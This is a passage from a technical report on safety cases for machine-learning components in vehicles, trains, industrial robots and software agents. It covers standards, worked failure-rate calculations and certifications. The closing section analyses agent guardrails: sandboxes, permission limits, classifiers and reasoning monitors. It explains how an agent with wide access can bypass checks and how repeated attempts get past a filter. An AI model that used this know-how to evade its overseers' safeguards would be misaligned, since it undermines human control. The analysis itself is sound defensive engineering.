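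ISO/PAS 8800 applies wherever engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to AI, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for something else. A learned monitor therefore falls under the same rules as a learned detector. The document does not cover hazard analysis, which engineers carry out for the whole vehicle before passing the resulting requirements down. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed rules for every application because uses of AI differ so much and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument.

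The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example by Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It uses the stop-sign detector that also illustrates AMLAS, and shows more of the surrounding system. One component prepares the camera images and may reject any that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged sensor. A rejection can put the whole vehicle into a safe state. The network then draws a box around each sign and identifies its type. A database combines the results with information from other channels, and a decision component selects an action.

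The requirements are the same as in the AMLAS example, including detection in 95% of frames and false reports in fewer than 1%. The detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss the same few signs, such as faded ones, in every frame, so the safety case also needs a requirement measured per sign.

The limit on false reports relies on the rest of the vehicle. At ten frames a second, a false report in 1% of frames means 360 false reports an hour. The decision component has to filter these out, for example by checking a map, so the safety case gives this filter a large credit for preventing unnecessary stops.

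Hawkins also describes how developers check the data. They have about 52,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign and keep 20% of each kind for internal tests. Signs warning about particular animals are rare, so the developers merge them into one class. They also discard surplus pictures of speed-limit signs. They accept pictures from a different camera than the target vehicle's because the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance. Labellers learn to draw the box around the whole sign even when a branch covers part of it, and other people check random samples of the labels.

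Training starts from a network used in an autonomous truck, which saves time because the road scenes are similar. The truck's safety evidence does not transfer, because further training changes the network's parameters and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*).

The tests concentrate on fog, which is difficult for this vehicle's sensors. The detector must recognise stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Testers add more and more artificial haze until the detector fails. It meets the required precision score of 0.90 up to a haze value of 0.5. An engineer would still have to relate the haze value to visibility in metres.

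ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the people responsible for the whole vehicle, who might then fit a conventional visibility sensor that stops the vehicle in denser fog. The safety case would rely on the detector up to the limit and on the sensor beyond it.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK uses one learned component to monitor another, a learned detector. Its safety case covers very simple conditions: a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, a car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

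When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK uses a trained detector to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK applies the brakes only if every check passes, and then at full force.

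The autoencoder is the out-of-distribution monitor, and it examines only the part of the picture that contains the supposed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole picture. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or box took up too little of the picture to trigger it. They also switched the monitor off for objects closer than ten metres, where it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders.

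An independent team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated pictures that its developers had not used. The table gives the main results with and without the monitor.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per picture, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per picture, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per picture, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
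| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces too many false positives to meet the requirement against ghost braking, so the monitor is a protective measure for that hazard. Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false positives from 330 to 23 and rejected every simple shape in the test, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

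The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but SMIRK with the monitor meets only the 3% limit.

In the published breakdown, all 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, and in 2,546 of them the monitor rejected the male road worker, the only man in this set of pictures. The training pictures contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. The monitor probably rejected the road worker because his clothes were unlike these, although the detector had recognised him correctly. A single rejection can prevent braking, because SMIRK permanently treats an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it.

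This trade-off is defensible when the car has a driver, who can brake for the road worker but cannot stop a ghost braking event. In a driverless car, the monitor would make the ASIL C failure less frequent by making the ASIL D failure more frequent. The manufacturer would have to choose a new threshold for the monitor and repeat the tests.

The false-positive rate also depends on the mix of test pictures. About 96% of the pictures within 80 metres contain a pedestrian, whereas most pictures from a real road contain none. Nearly all the false positives that the monitor removed came from the 4% without a pedestrian, so the detector alone mistook something for a pedestrian in about 5% of those pictures. A false positive in this test can also mean that the detector found a real pedestrian but drew a badly fitting box, so not every false positive represents ghost braking.

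Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian at the first opportunity and avoided 23 of the 25 collisions. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and SMIRK barely slowed the car. In the other, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in both cases but had too little distance to stop. It never braked for a shape, and repeating all the scenarios with slightly different values also gave successful results.

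Even if all 26 runs with shapes counted as independent tests, they would be too few to show with 95% confidence that SMIRK brakes for fewer than one in ten such objects, which would take 29 passes. The shapes are also a poor substitute for the shadows, signs and animals on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limited variety of their simulated scenes and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, describes a future version that would retrain its network every night for the individual car. Each retrained version would need new evidence.

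The same difficulty arises in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023), which calculates the overall risk of a braking system with a similar monitor, also using simulated data. The result is valid only if unusual cases are as common in the data as on the road, which the paper acknowledges may be impossible to guarantee. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that successive pictures are independent.

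### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where operators can largely ignore unexpected obstacles. On open tracks, a driverless freight train must detect them itself. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated whether cameras could do this for trains running at up to 120 km/h.

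The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. The paper considers this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. It assumes that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice a day, and that a camera channel misses 4% of obstacles. From published results, it concludes that no current channel, trained or conventional, misses fewer than 2%. Even at 2%, one channel would fail at a rate of 2/24 × 0.02 = 0.0017 per hour, about 17,000 times the target.

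Each module therefore combines two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train carries three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree. If all the channels fail independently, the probability that they all miss an obstacle is the product of their individual miss rates.

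| Design | Chance that every channel misses | Missed obstacles per hour | Below 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | no |
| One module with two channels | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | no |
| Three modules, conventional channels only | 0.04³ = 0.000064 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | no |
| Three modules with six channels | 0.04⁶ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | yes |

(For one module, Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from their own inputs. Both figures are far above the target.)

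The third row is a removal test. Without the neural networks, the system misses the target by a factor of about 50, so the networks are protective measures. Together they receive a credit of more than 15,000, far more than a trained channel in a car would receive under the D(D) + QM(D) split.

This credit depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. At two obstacles a day, the target allows the system to miss about one in 830,000. If more than that share of obstacles look so much like the track bed that all six channels overlook them, the design fails to meet the target however well the channels perform otherwise. Testing would require about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss to rule out such a shared weakness with 95% confidence.

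Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test that needs less data. For each picture, a program finds the pixels essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' pixel patterns are related. If they are, developers retrain the network with other data or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues do not report running this test.

It is doubtful that the test measures the right thing. Two good detectors should both use the pixels that show the obstacle, so their patterns may be related because both work well. Two channels can also use different pixels and still miss the same grey rock. Failing to find an association also does not prove that there is none. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss is more direct. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, two independent channels should both miss about 16 of 10,000, so a count of 100 would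 show that they are not independent. This is feasible for one module, but not for all six channels together.

Engineers use a separate procedure to look for kinds of obstacle that a channel has never learned. They group the pictures that the network recognises into classes, then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database until every class has appeared. Next, they calculate how many more draws would probably reveal an overlooked kind of obstacle if one existed at a given frequency. If those draws reveal none, they conclude that the classes are complete. For a kind that makes up one obstacle in 1,000, this takes about 3,000 draws for 95% confidence, and the procedure cannot reveal a kind missing from the database.

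Bad weather can disable both cameras of a module. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect when fog removes all shapes from the picture, which triggers an emergency stop. However, their hazard rate covers only missed obstacles. A false alarm from any of the six channels also stops the train, so false stops could be about six times as frequent as with one channel.

European railway standards do not yet accept this argument. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against systematic errors, which include gaps in training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows the failure model to include errors left over from training.

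### The UN regulation on automated driving

International rules for driverless road vehicles now also centre on a safety case. A United Nations forum adopted the first such rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, so they do not cover an emergency brake that only assists a driver.

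The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

The secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would do so "roughly one month" after the vote. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement because it gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

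GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal under which the safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must record safety-relevant data and monitor the vehicles after sale.

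According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these elements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes an approach with no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. The manufacturer must therefore divide the required safety among components and justify the credit for each one.

Suppose a manufacturer turns an existing car into a driverless taxi and keeps its emergency brake. The brake's QM rating for missed pedestrians relied on a driver who is no longer there. The brake can remain a risk reducer only if the new driving system meets its safety target without the brake. If the driving system was tested with the brake switched on, some of the good results may be due to the brake, and the manufacturer has to repeat the analysis without the brake's interventions.

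## Industrial robots and machinery

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025) describes safety cases as the exception among machine builders, unlike in the car industry. A machine builder usually gives each safety function a required performance level (PL) and shows that the equipment achieves it. When engineers set these levels, they may therefore also decide whether to rely on a machine-learning person detector, without writing down an argument for the decision.

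### How ISO 13849 sets a performance level

To find the required level, the engineer imagines the machine without the safety function and asks whether an injury would heal or could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could usually avoid the harm.

| Required level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL |
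|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| PL b | slight injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| PL c | slight injury, frequent, hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare, avoidable | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| PL d | serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
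| PL e | serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

A large robot arm can kill, and people walk up to it many times a shift. Its protective stop therefore needs performance level (PL) e if people could hardly avoid the arm, and PL d if they usually could. If an engineer rates the arm as avoidable because a camera slows it and gives people time to step back, the protective stop's permitted failure rate rises tenfold. The safety case then relies on the camera, although no calculation includes it.

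The level that the equipment achieves depends on three properties:

- The *category* describes the architecture. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, which one fault can disable. Category 2 adds an automatic test of that channel. Categories 3 and 4 must keep working after any single fault, which usually takes two channels, and Category 4 must also withstand faults that build up unnoticed.
- *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the equipment detects by itself.
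- The *mean time to dangerous failure* describes how reliable the hardware of a channel is.

ISO 13849 also requires measures against systematic faults and, from Category 2 upwards, against common causes.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, shows how the figures fit together. In a billion hours, the certification company exida expects 2,801 dangerous failures that the sensor's diagnostics detect and 150 that they miss. The total of 2,951 means one dangerous failure in about 39 years (the certificate gives 38), and the diagnostic coverage is 2,801 / 2,951 = 95%. A detected failure can trigger a stop, so only the other 150 count towards the failure rate, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together with a Category 2 architecture, this gives PL d.

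Like PFDavg, these figures leave out the people whom a sensor overlooks while it is working properly.

In their bachelor thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried to apply ISO 13849 to a trained network that decides from a camera image whether someone may enter a hazardous area. The network's best version was right 97% of the time for a small group of people in unchanging surroundings. The students attribute the poor fit between the standard and the network to the standard's assumption that identical inputs give identical outputs. But a frozen network normally meets that assumption, and the harder problem is that its specification is incomplete.

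### What ISO 10218 requires of a protective stop

ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the complete cell. Part 2's provisions take precedence over those of the general machinery standards where the two differ, according to its text, ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

The 2011 edition required PL d and Category 3 for all safety-related control functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition gives each function its own default level. A protective stop is mandatory and must end all the hazardous movements that the protective device is meant to control. Its default is PL d or SIL 2, as is the default for the function that limits the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop needs only PL c, probably because it is a backup that someone has to press, whereas the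 protective stop has to act automatically whenever a person comes too close.

The performance level applies to the whole chain, so a person detector that triggers the protective stop must meet PL d, whatever technology it uses.

A designer can depart from a default by doing a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with the defaults informative, but ISO's table of contents lists the annex on safety function performance as normative. Designers should therefore treat the defaults as requirements. Very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, are a separate class and usually need only PL b.

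KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists three ways to meet the new minimum: PL d with Category 3, SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If a function used the Sonair sensor and met the minimum the third way, the controller and the robot would have 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour left between them.

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027.

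### The distance formula for speed and separation monitoring

A robot without a fence can use *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the arm far enough from people that it can always stop before it reaches them. The 2025 edition took over most of its rules for this from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which gives the minimum distance as

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

The table applies the formula to an arm moving towards a person at full speed (1 metre per second) and at reduced speed (0.25 metres per second). The sensor and controller take 0.2 seconds to react. Braking takes 0.5 seconds at full speed and 0.2 seconds at reduced speed.

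| Term | Meaning | Full speed | Reduced speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks, at 1.6 m/s, before the arm stands still | 1.12 m | 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the arm moves before braking starts | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.25 m | 0.03 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 1.10 m | 1.10 m |
| Z | Uncertainty about the positions of person and arm | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
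| **S** | **Minimum distance** | **2.77 m** | **1.92 m** |

When someone comes closer than the minimum distance, the scanner or controller triggers a protective stop. The robot can cut its power at once, brake and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on. In the last case, another safety function has to check that the arm stays still.

A trained person detector can affect almost any term in the formula. If it tracks people and reports that they walk at only 0.8 metres per second, Sₕ halves and the full-speed distance shrinks by 0.56 metres. If it recognises outstretched hands, the designer may reduce C. Each such reduction takes credit for the detector, because the arm will not stop in time if the detector is wrong. The detector can also increase the distance. If it waits for three more pictures at ten a second, the person and the arm approach each other for another 0.3 seconds,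 which adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.3 = 0.78 metres.

### Three ways to add a learned camera

If a factory adds a camera with a trained model to a robot cell that already has a certified laser scanner, the camera's role depends on how the designer connects it.

| Design | What happens if the camera is wrong | Role of the camera | Level needed for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner stops the arm, camera slows it earlier | The scanner still stops the arm in time | Risk reducer | none |
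| Camera selects the scanner's active zone | The scanner may respond too late | Protective measure | PL d |
| Camera alone stops the arm | The arm keeps moving | Protective measure | PL d |

In the first design, the scanner's zone extends 2.77 metres, and the camera slows the arm when someone is five metres away. The factory gets fewer abrupt stops, and the scanner's zone is large enough even if the arm is at full speed. But an engineer might notice that the arm is normally slow by the time anyone reaches the zone, and so reduce the zone to 1.92 metres. If the camera then misses someone, the zone is 0.85 metres too short.

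In the second design, driverless trucks bring parts to the cell. When the camera recognises a truck, it switches the scanner to a one-metre zone so that deliveries do not stop the arm. If the camera mistakes a person with a cart for a truck, the scanner does not react until the person is one metre from the arm, although the arm needs a separation distance of 2.77 metres.

This design is easy to misjudge because every part of the stopping chain is certified. The scanner detects the person and issues the stop, while the wiring diagram shows the camera connected only to an input that selects the zone. The design would probably also pass an acceptance test, since the scanner stops the arm correctly in either zone. Even unplugging the camera may not reveal that safety depends on it if the controller then switches to the large zone. The removal test has to take away the camera's information but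 leave the small zone in use. Without that information, nothing supports the claim that the small zone is active only when no person is near.

The camera is also far from meeting PL d. If people approach ten times an hour and the camera mistakes one in 1,000 for a truck, it selects the wrong zone 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Driverless trucks commonly enlarge their scanner's zone as they speed up, so the sensor that measures their speed becomes part of the safety function. A camera that selects the zone is likewise part of the safety function unless a conventional device confirms its choice. For example, the controller could permit the small zone only when a row of light barriers detects the length and height of a truck. The camera's mistakes could then cause unnecessary stops but could not shrink the zone for a person. A camera that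 lets the arm restart after finding the cell empty needs the same kind of confirmation, or the performance level (PL) required of the safety function.

The third design is the easiest to classify. The camera makes the safety decision (level A1 in TR 5469) and must be dependable enough for PL d on its own. At ten approaches an hour, it must miss fewer than one in ten million, as calculated for learned monitors. For a very weak robot that needs only PL b, the limit is one in a million. Showing this by testing would still take about three million approaches without a miss.

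A factory that wants to use the third design eventually can collect evidence while running the first. Whenever the scanner stops the arm, the camera should already have slowed it, so the factory can count the camera's misses without endangering anyone. Wolny and colleagues describe a similar strategy, in which human supervision decreases as field data gradually strengthen the safety argument. A few hundred recorded approaches could support a modest credit, but a single cell cannot record enough to support PL d.

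### Guidance on AI in machines

*Safety of machinery* (2021), also called ISO/TR 22100-5, is a short report on machine learning by ISO's technical committee for machine safety. It distinguishes uses of AI that can affect safety through the machine's function from uses that cannot. Its example of a use that cannot is a packaging robot that learns how best to load pieces of varying size onto a pallet. The permitted dimensions and weight of the load are fixed in advance, so the learning adds no new hazard.

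According to the report, whether AI immediately affects safety depends on what it is meant to optimise and how the machine's design implements this. The same packaging robot would therefore have safety implications if its program could also choose the arm's speed or build a stack that might topple. The report covers only learning that stays within specified limits. It also excludes safety-related sensors, so it can help with the camera that slows the arm in the first design but not with the other two.

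Wolny and colleagues discuss an AI person detector used as a safety component in a machine. In their interpretation, a frozen detector falls outside the EU's high-risk class only if a harmonised standard covers it, so its legal status could depend on how fast the standards committees work. Under the European Commission's later draft guidelines, a detector sold separately would be high-risk even if a harmonised standard covered it.

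The paper also reports that AI already monitors the danger zone of circular saws and helps to steer guided vehicles and construction machines. Some of these uses are on the market as assistance functions, and Wolny and colleagues expect that such functions could later become safety functions. They found no detailed safety case for AI in machinery that others could follow, and they propose to develop one publicly so that engineers can name and dispute its arguments.

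### What IEC TS 62998-1 adds for new kinds of sensor

Older device standards, mainly the IEC 61496 series, cover particular technologies such as light barriers. They are based on typical indoor conditions and on test objects that represent parts of an adult's body by shape and reflectivity. They give little guidance on radar, combinations of sensors, or cameras that must distinguish people from other objects. General standards such as ISO 13849 allow such sensors but give too little guidance on whether a sensor will still detect people in fog or against an unusual background.

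The specification IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2019), applies where device standards are missing or incomplete. The first product TÜV Rheinland certified under it was a conventional device, an outdoor laser scanner from the German manufacturer SICK (TÜV Rheinland, *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*).

A draft, available in Slovenian as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), would turn the specification into a full international standard. It was open for voting until 1 May 2026, with publication planned for September 2027. The draft requires manufacturers to define the classes of object that a sensor detects, their physical properties and the environmental conditions. It ties the sensor's performance class to a PL or SIL and limits how often environmental influences may stop the sensor from detecting objects. The hardware figures in ISO 13849 do not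 cover these losses of detection. A sensor can output a confidence value with each decision. The draft also caps the performance class of two combined sensors.

The draft distinguishes a *safety-related zone* from an *automation-related zone*, in which the sensor only supports the machine's ordinary work. In the first camera design, the camera observes only an automation-related zone. If an engineer shrinks the scanner's zone, part of the camera's zone becomes safety-related. Recording the two zones would make this change harder to overlook.

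The draft lists classification among the sensor functions it covers, so it does not exclude trained detectors. But its normative references include no AI standard, and it has no rules for training data. A manufacturer can use the draft to specify what a detector must achieve, but needs other sources, such as TR 5469, to justify how the network was developed. The draft also does not cover proven-in-use arguments, so a manufacturer cannot use it to claim a performance class based on years of uneventful service as an assistance function.

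### What recent certificates cover

The Sonair certificate, dated 29 June 2026, covers hardware version 1.3.5 and software version 2.0.0. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or objects above a certain size in a protective zone and bring the machine to a safe state, or keep it in one. The sensor does not have to distinguish a person from a box, and the certificate mentions no trained model. The certificate is therefore evidence for a conventional presence detector, even if a robot maker uses the sensor alongside AI.

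In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta made the boldest claim for a trained detector, announcing that its AI camera sensor, NeuraSafe, had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor stops a machine when it detects someone in a critical zone. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to "TÜV", a name shared by several testing companies, and presents the sensor as a replacement for fences.

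Invanta's announcement does not name the certifier or state whether the assessors examined the trained model. They may have certified the whole chain from camera image to machine stop, or only the camera hardware, its self-tests and its outputs, which would leave the user responsible for checking how well the network recognises people. A buyer should ask for the certificate and the safety manual before giving the sensor any credit in a safety case.

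Even on the most favourable reading, SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, below the default for a robot's protective stop. A designer using NeuraSafe alone to stop a large robot would first have to justify a lower level through the more extensive risk assessment. Invanta says it is working on higher levels. It also sells a cheaper sensor, NeuraSmart, as a complementary safety system, which would normally make it a risk reducer.

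The scope of testing is also unclear for LUIS's AI camera for construction machines. The German construction industry's accident insurer tested the camera in March 2025 under two of its own test principles, GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. LUIS advertises the result together with the camera's AI, but passing these tests does not by itself show that the assessors checked how often the network misses people.

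Other recent products measure distance. Sensory Robotics (2026) announced a UL-certified system that slows a robot as someone approaches and then stops it. It uses time-of-flight sensing, which calculates distance from the time light takes to return. SICK's safeVisionary2 camera uses the same principle and has a PL c certificate, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Engineers can specify such a measurement without training data. SICK offers trained person detection in a different product, Visionary AI-Assist. Vollmuth's *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes it as a sensor for outdoor collision protection.

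Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* presents a prototype trained detector that recognises people near robots and is meant to be more efficient than light barriers. But a Fraunhofer IKS white paper on the same subject says that technical and legal problems still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. None of the certificates and announcements above shows that a trained person detector has reached PL d.

### Robots without a simple safe state

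The three camera designs assume that a stopped arm is harmless. This is mostly true of a fixed arm, although its gripper may drop a load when the power fails. A mobile robot that stops may block an escape route, roll down a ramp or stand in the path of a forklift. A two-legged robot falls over if a stop cuts its power while it is standing.

Suppose such a robot is 1.7 metres tall and the arm's distance formula applies to it. If a protective stop cuts the power, the robot may fall towards the person, so the minimum distance grows by up to 1.7 metres. The robot could instead sit down under control, but if that takes two seconds rather than the arm's half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover another 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 metres.

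The robot also needs a working balance controller to sit down, and developers often train this controller in simulation. If the safety case relies on the robot sitting down safely, the balance controller is a protective measure, and its failure is a failure of the protective stop. The safety case does not depend on the balance controller after the stop begins if the stop always cuts the power and the cell has room for the robot to fall.

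False alarms also matter more for two-legged robots than for fixed arms. Stopping a fixed arm unnecessarily interrupts production for a few seconds, but stopping a two-legged robot may make it fall on someone. If the robot stops unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and someone is close enough to be hit in one of every 1,000 such stops, it endangers someone 10⁻⁵ times per hour on average. That is ten times the upper limit for dangerous failures at PL d. A more sensitive person detector could therefore increase the total risk by causing more unnecessary stops.

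Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* suggests that humanoid robots could use the ultrasonic sensor as a backstop to cameras and AI. The sensor can provide the detection, but the last step of its certified function is to bring the machine to a safe state, which the robot's manufacturer has to supply.

Standards are more developed for wheeled robots than for legged ones. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and whose operators are working adults, so it does not cover a robot that walks through a shop or a station. An ISO working group began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, in 2025 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until a finished standard defines a safe state for these robots, each manufacturer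 has to define one and show which components the robot needs to reach it.

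## Guardrails and monitors for software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading documents, writing code and using tools such as a database or an email account. It can delete a company's records or send confidential files to a stranger, often before anyone can stop it. Companies therefore put safeguards around their agents, using both ordinary software and trained models.

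The term a developer uses for a safeguard does not show whether a safety case relies on that safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes all mitigations for advanced models as "protective measures", including safeguards that no argument depends on. This is close to the broad usage of ISO 12100.

### Safeguards and permissions

| Safeguard | What it does | Usual technology |
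|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Lets the agent's account perform only certain actions on certain data | ordinary software |
| Isolation | Runs the agent's code in a closed environment (a *sandbox*) that can reach only listed services | ordinary software |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person confirms it | a person, plus ordinary software that holds the action |
| Input classifier | Blocks harmful requests, or documents with planted instructions, before the agent reads them | trained model |
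| Output classifier | Blocks harmful text or code before it leaves the system | trained model |
| Action monitor | Checks what the agent does with its tools | rules or a trained model |
| Reasoning monitor | Reads the agent's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*) for signs of unauthorised plans | trained model |

Engineers can specify a permission limit without training data, for example by stating that an account may read a table but not delete from it. A programming mistake or a wrong setting can still make the limit fail, but engineers know how to review and test for both.

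Permission limits also make it possible to list the hazards. A robot arm has a limited reach, so an engineer can work out what it might hit. An agent that writes and runs code can do anything its account allows, including things nobody considered when assigning the task. The list of hazards is short if the account can only request the deletion of customer records, but nobody can complete it if the account has an administrator's password for the whole server. It is therefore safer to list hazards from the agent's permissions than from its tasks.

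### An agent that deletes customer records

Suppose a company has an agent that tidies its customer database and makes 10,000 deletion requests a year. One request in 500, or 20 a year, would wrongly delete the record of a customer who still has an open contract, usually because the agent confuses two customers with similar names. The company tolerates permanently losing such a record at most once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, so it needs a risk reduction factor of 200.

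The agent cannot delete anything itself. It sends each request to a small conventional program, the only one its sandbox can reach. The program looks up the customer in the contract system and refuses if a contract is open. The contract system is out of date for one customer in 1,000, so this check lets through 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 wrong deletions a year. An employee must also approve each request, an input classifier screens incoming emails, and a trained monitor reads the agent's reasoning. The employee misses one wrong request in ten, and the monitor misses one in four of the wrong requests that the employee approves.

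| What the engineer removes | Records lost per year | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Contract check | 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 | protective measure |
| Sandbox | unknown, because the agent's code could bypass the check and delete many records at once | protective measure |
| Employee, classifier and monitor together | 0.02 | risk reducers |

The removal test takes away the last three together because each might be making up for another. The safety case relies only on the two conventional safeguards.

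The company therefore has to develop and test the contract check to a much stricter standard than ordinary office software. If the check reduced losses only by the factor of 10 that process plants allow for an ordinary control system, the company would still lose two records a year. The company also has to keep the agent away from the data that the check uses. If the agent can edit the contract system, the same confusion of names might lead it to close the wrong customer's contract and then delete the record, and the check would not block the deletion.

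The figure of one in 1,000 also assumes the agent's mistakes are unrelated to outdated contract entries. Suppose five of the 20 wrong requests arise because the agent relies on an entry that lists a running contract as closed. The check reads the same entry and lets all five through, which is 50 times the limit. The company therefore has to measure how often the check fails on the agent's actual mistakes, not on a random sample of customers.

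Now suppose the company gives the agent an administrator account so that it can repair damaged records that the check rejects. Its deletions no longer go through the check, so the safety case relies on the employee and the monitor. An engineer who knows only that the monitor misses 5% of wrong deletions on average would calculate 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 lost records a year, which just meets the limit. The true figure is 0.5, because both safeguards depend on the agent's description of what it is doing. The employee reads its summary and the monitor reads its reasoning, and both will look correct if the agent has misidentified the customer without detecting the error.

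The employee's miss rate is probably even higher than one in ten, because people who approve hundreds of correct requests in a row tend to stop reading them. The employee sees about 40 requests per working day, and a wrong one only every two or three weeks.

The company could repair the argument without improving either safeguard. It could keep every deleted record for 90 days in a store that the agent cannot reach, and have a conventional program restore any record that belongs to a customer with an open contract. If this program is as dependable as the original check, the loss returns to 0.02 a year, and the employee and the monitor are risk reducers again. Many of an agent's actions can be undone in this way, which is an advantage over machinery, though it does not help if the agent leaks a password.

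### Why an average block rate misleads

Developers often report how many harmful requests a filter blocks. A filter that blocks 99% sounds dependable, but people can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

| Independent attempts | At least one gets through, 1% miss rate | At least one gets through, 0.1% miss rate |
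|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
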